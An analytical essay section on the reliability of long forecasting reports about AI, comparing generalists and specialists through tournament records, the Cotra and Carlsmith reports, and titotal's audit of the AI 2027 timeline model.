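Foundations could afford to pay for more review than they usually do. In the discussion of *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts*, a commenter wrote that their last review had taken 10 to 15 hours. Reviewing a 200-page forecast takes longer, but five reviewers spending 40 hours each would add only 200 hours to a project like Cotra's, which took more than a year. The commenter thought the experts' other commitments were a bigger obstacle. Some of the experts Muehlhauser approached weren't interested.

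### Weak links in long reports

Yudkowsky objects to the format, arguing that any bureaucracy can pay for a report full of equations and graphs, and that the sincere person who writes it will somehow reach a conclusion that doesn't shock the bureaucracy. He tells an old story about a retired engineer who repairs a machine by making one chalk mark, then bills $5 for the mark and $495 for knowing where to put it. Yudkowsky compares ordering a 169-page report to paying for the $5 mark, and he considers the report's length no evidence that its author has the kind of knowledge the engineer billed $495 for.

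A critic of Cotra's forecast made a related argument on LessWrong in 2026. Estimating a quantity by multiplying several numbers assumes that each number is roughly right, and the product has no connection to reality if any one of them has none. When they are all roughly right, the method often works because some errors cancel out. If five numbers are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2^√5, or 4.7, compared with 32 if all five errors pointed the same way.

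The critic therefore thought that analysts could estimate the value of bed nets, because each part of that calculation resembles something people have studied, but could not estimate the date of transformative AI or the welfare ranges of animals. The critic's main example was Cotra's evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematodes. Alexander's point that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out did not reassure the critic, because a method that produces absurd extremes gives readers little reason to trust its middle estimates.

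However, the effect of one bad number depends on the calculation. If an analyst overestimates the number of hens in a campaign by a factor of 1,000, the estimated benefit is 1,000 times too high. The same error in Cotra's training requirement would have moved her date by only about five years. The critic had good reason to distrust the evolution anchor, but Cotra's forecast went wrong mainly because of algorithmic progress, for which she did have a few measurements.

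In 2015, one commenter had to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. To avoid false precision, the commenter explained this to readers and gave them a flowchart of possible developments and how to respond to each. A foundation might learn more from such a chart than from a median date, but it would still need rough probabilities for the branches before it could divide its money between AI and bed nets.

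Long reports also let other people find the mistakes. Kokotajlo, for instance, could put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet. Nobody can do this with an expert's unspoken sense of where to put the chalk mark. The engineer's customer could at least check whether the machine worked, but a forecast of 2050 may take decades to check.

### A question without specialists

Generalists can reply that no existing specialist could replace them. By Ballantyne's definition, a neuroscientist who predicts when AI will match people is trespassing on machine learning and economics, and a machine learning researcher who predicts how AI will affect growth is trespassing too. His argument gives both reason to be less confident, but it doesn't help a foundation choose which of them to hire.

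AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes a similar case for original forecasts. It found nothing close to a consensus among experts, most of whom didn't seem to have thought much about the question. In a 2023 survey, AI academics' median date for artificial general intelligence was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition, so a forecaster who wanted to defer to them would first have to choose between those dates.

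Training in a particular discipline may not make much difference either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which describes a panel that regularly answers questions about AI, found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also found few differences between these experts and superforecasters, though where they differed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress. This doesn't show that expertise is useless, since all these groups may have learned from the same public debate. But if economists, say, had a decisive insight into the pace of AI, their forecasts should have stood out.

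Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks and reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, argued in 2025 that people defer too much to technical researchers on strategy. Experiments give technical researchers frequent feedback, but strategists get very little, so someone who does excellent experiments might hold bad strategic views for years without finding out. Nanda thinks a strategist needs enough technical knowledge to notice a deeply confused idea, or easy access to people who would, and that being able to write efficient code matters much less.

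Nanda's argument weakens specialists' claim to authority on strategy, but it doesn't give generalists that authority. Generalists lack feedback too, and writing several long reports may not have made them better judges.

### What the forecasting records show

Forecasting tournaments are one way to get feedback. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock was puzzled that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, which made it unclear what "expert" meant (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

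Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. Those who drew on many ideas, whom he called foxes, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who relied on one big theory. Experts also did little better on their own subjects than on others. The foxes were experts too, so their accuracy, which people often cite in favour of generalists, is evidence for thinking broadly but not for going without training.

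The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament compared the two groups more directly. Subject experts matched superforecasters overall and beat them on three tests of language models. The Brier score is one way to measure the difference. It is the square of the gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event.

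| Test that AI passed | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| General knowledge | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Reading comprehension | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Average | | 0.77 | | 0.50 |

Expertise helped, but the experts still scored twice as badly as someone who answered 50% every time would have. The claim in the headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025) that they "were all wrong" is fair for these three questions, but three is a small sample, and anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have missed all of them.

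In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the 18 months of AI progress that followed. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, included his own forecasts.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
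|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can do with 80% reliability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
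| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. These specialists' median was 28 years too late, which appears to be a larger error than Cotra's. Todd's programming forecast was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, so a generalist came closer than the typical specialist. But he had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematics problem by the end of 2027.

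These results cover a period of very fast progress, so anyone who always expects fast progress will look good, though they would have done badly if AI had stalled. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, so they didn't underestimate everything. By the spring of 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have more impact than they had expected nine months earlier, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

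Long-range forecasters need a long time to build a track record. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) reports that the questions had horizons of six months to more than six years, and that only 69 had clear answers by June 2023. At this pace, a foundation cannot find out who is good at forecasting 2060 before it has to decide what to do.

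AI may soon supply much of superforecasters' skill. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. But Carlsmith's premises are conditional, and researchers still need to find out how well AI handles conditional questions, such as how a particular election result would affect the stock market.

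### The audit of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described in detail how AI might become superhuman in 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. They also published a model forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work far faster and more cheaply than a person.

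That June, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2025) published an audit of the model and its code, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. Titotal is a computational physicist and claims no expertise in AI.

The simpler version of the model uses METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks AI can do by how long they take people. In early 2025, AI could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The model gave about a 40% probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together then take:

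4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the time horizon is infinite, like output in Roodman's model of growth.

| Time horizon | Months needed if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Months needed if each is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 8.6 |
| 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours, or about six weeks of work | 45 | 29.3 |
| 262,144 hours, or about 130 years of work | 90 | 39.5 |
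| Infinite | Never | 45 |

The 45 months don't depend on what AI can do at the start. On this curve, an AI that could manage only tasks lasting a nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. A Reddit user ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and still got a median date of 2035.

The authors treated the 10% as certain, although the dates depended heavily on it. They also argued that progress was accelerating because companies now released models sooner after training them. Titotal showed that the shorter delays counted against acceleration, because they make recent releases look closer together than the underlying advances were. With only 11 data points, two curves could fit the past almost equally well, yet one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

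Some of the problems were in how the authors presented the model. They described their preferred version as fitting a curve to benchmark results, but its code used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. A graph they had shared widely did not come from the model. Titotal also wrongly accused them of leaving a parameter out of their write-up, then found it in a table and apologised.

Two of the authors, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, thanked titotal and offered a $500 reward. They agreed to correct the graph, drop the argument about release delays and explain their choice of dates more clearly. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and defended including important factors that nobody could yet measure. They had a point, because leaving out a factor amounts to assuming it has no effect. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed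 the critique but argued that titotal had sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but defended using imperfect models. Titotal preferred plans that would work across a wide range of dates.

In December 2025 the authors replaced the model, and their median date for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 or 2028 to 2032. AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, not to new evidence. Titotal had criticised that part of the old model in June, and the authors had replied that they hadn't had time to look at the criticism closely.

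The forecasts then moved earlier again. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, probably in large part because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

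The audit therefore showed that the original dates did not follow from the data, but it did not show that the dates were wrong. The November forecast relies on an estimate of the speed-up from METR that did not exist when titotal wrote. Cotra documented her forecast far more carefully and still seems to have missed by about twenty years, so Yudkowsky is right that the quality of a forecast's write-up is a poor guide to its accuracy.

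Titotal was also trespassing, but under conditions Ballantyne would accept. A computational physicist often has to check whether code matches its description and whether a curve behaves sensibly, and these checks are much the same when the subject is AI. Titotal mostly declined to judge the guesses about AI engineering. Later, titotal helped catch a mistake by professional forecasters. The LEAP report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it was the share of the panel that experts expected to say progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording.

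### Would a specialist have avoided the mistakes?

| Work | Main fields | Outside scrutiny | What went wrong | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser on consciousness, 2017 | Philosophy of mind, neuroscience, animal behaviour | Interviews, and detailed comments from Chalmers | Readers cannot trace the probabilities to evidence | Muehlhauser, who did not claim to have justified them |
| Carlsmith on the brain, 2020 | Neuroscience, physics, computing | More than 30 experts | No clear error, but an unrepresentative sample of experts | Carlsmith |
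| Cotra on timelines, 2020 | Machine learning, neuroscience, biology, economics | Reviews of drafts | Algorithmic progress much too slow | nostalgebraist and Hobbhahn, before Epoch AI's data confirmed it |
| Carlsmith on power-seeking AI, 2021 | Philosophy, machine learning, politics | 12 published reviews, then superforecasters | He more than doubled his 5% in about a year | Several reviewers had thought it too low |
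| Davidson on growth, 2021 | Economics, history, AI | Eight published reviews | One condition too narrow, and a weak argument about poor countries | Korinek and another economist |
| Rethink Priorities on welfare ranges, 2023 | Philosophy, psychology, animal science | Specialists on the team | Salmon received a value for crabs | A commenter |
| AI 2027's timeline model, 2025 | Forecasting, machine learning | Hundreds of readers of the scenario, some of whom saw only parts | An implausible curve, and code that did not match the write-up | A computational physicist |

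An economist would probably have avoided Davidson's mistakes. Korinek corrected him on the general conditions for growth to accelerate, a standard subject in growth theory. A development economist would have known why poor countries often don't use technology that already exists. Davidson's reviewers supplied this knowledge, but only after he had built his argument.

Cotra's case is less clear. A machine learning specialist in 2020 would have found the same few measurements of algorithmic progress. Using the main one without her downward adjustment would have removed less than half of the error. The surveyed AI researchers' forecast for mathematics suggests that most specialists would not have guessed the rest. But someone experienced with such data might have used a range of growth rates, as Hobbhahn did two years later.

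Hiring a single neuroscientist to estimate the brain's computing power could have made the result worse. Zador and Jonas disagreed about how much detail a model needs, and either could have written a confident report that might have left readers unaware of how divided the field was. Muehlhauser's subject, consciousness, has the same problem, because a specialist would probably have started from a favourite theory.

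No specialist could have told Carlsmith the probability that AI would take power from humans. But a historian of industrial disasters or arms control might have had useful evidence on one of his premises, about whether governments would recover control after a trillion dollars of damage. His reviewers, though, came mainly from philosophy, AI safety and forecasting.

Rethink Priorities had fish specialists on its team, but this did not prevent the mistake about salmon, which arose in the statistical model that combined the team's findings. A fish specialist who checked every input to that model might well have caught it.

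Experience in building simulations would have been more useful than expertise in AI for checking AI 2027's model. Anyone with that experience could have tried an absurd starting value and seen that it hardly mattered. That check would have exposed the curve's strange behaviour, but it would not have settled whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people still disagreed strongly about this, and that their answers could lead to vastly different forecasts.
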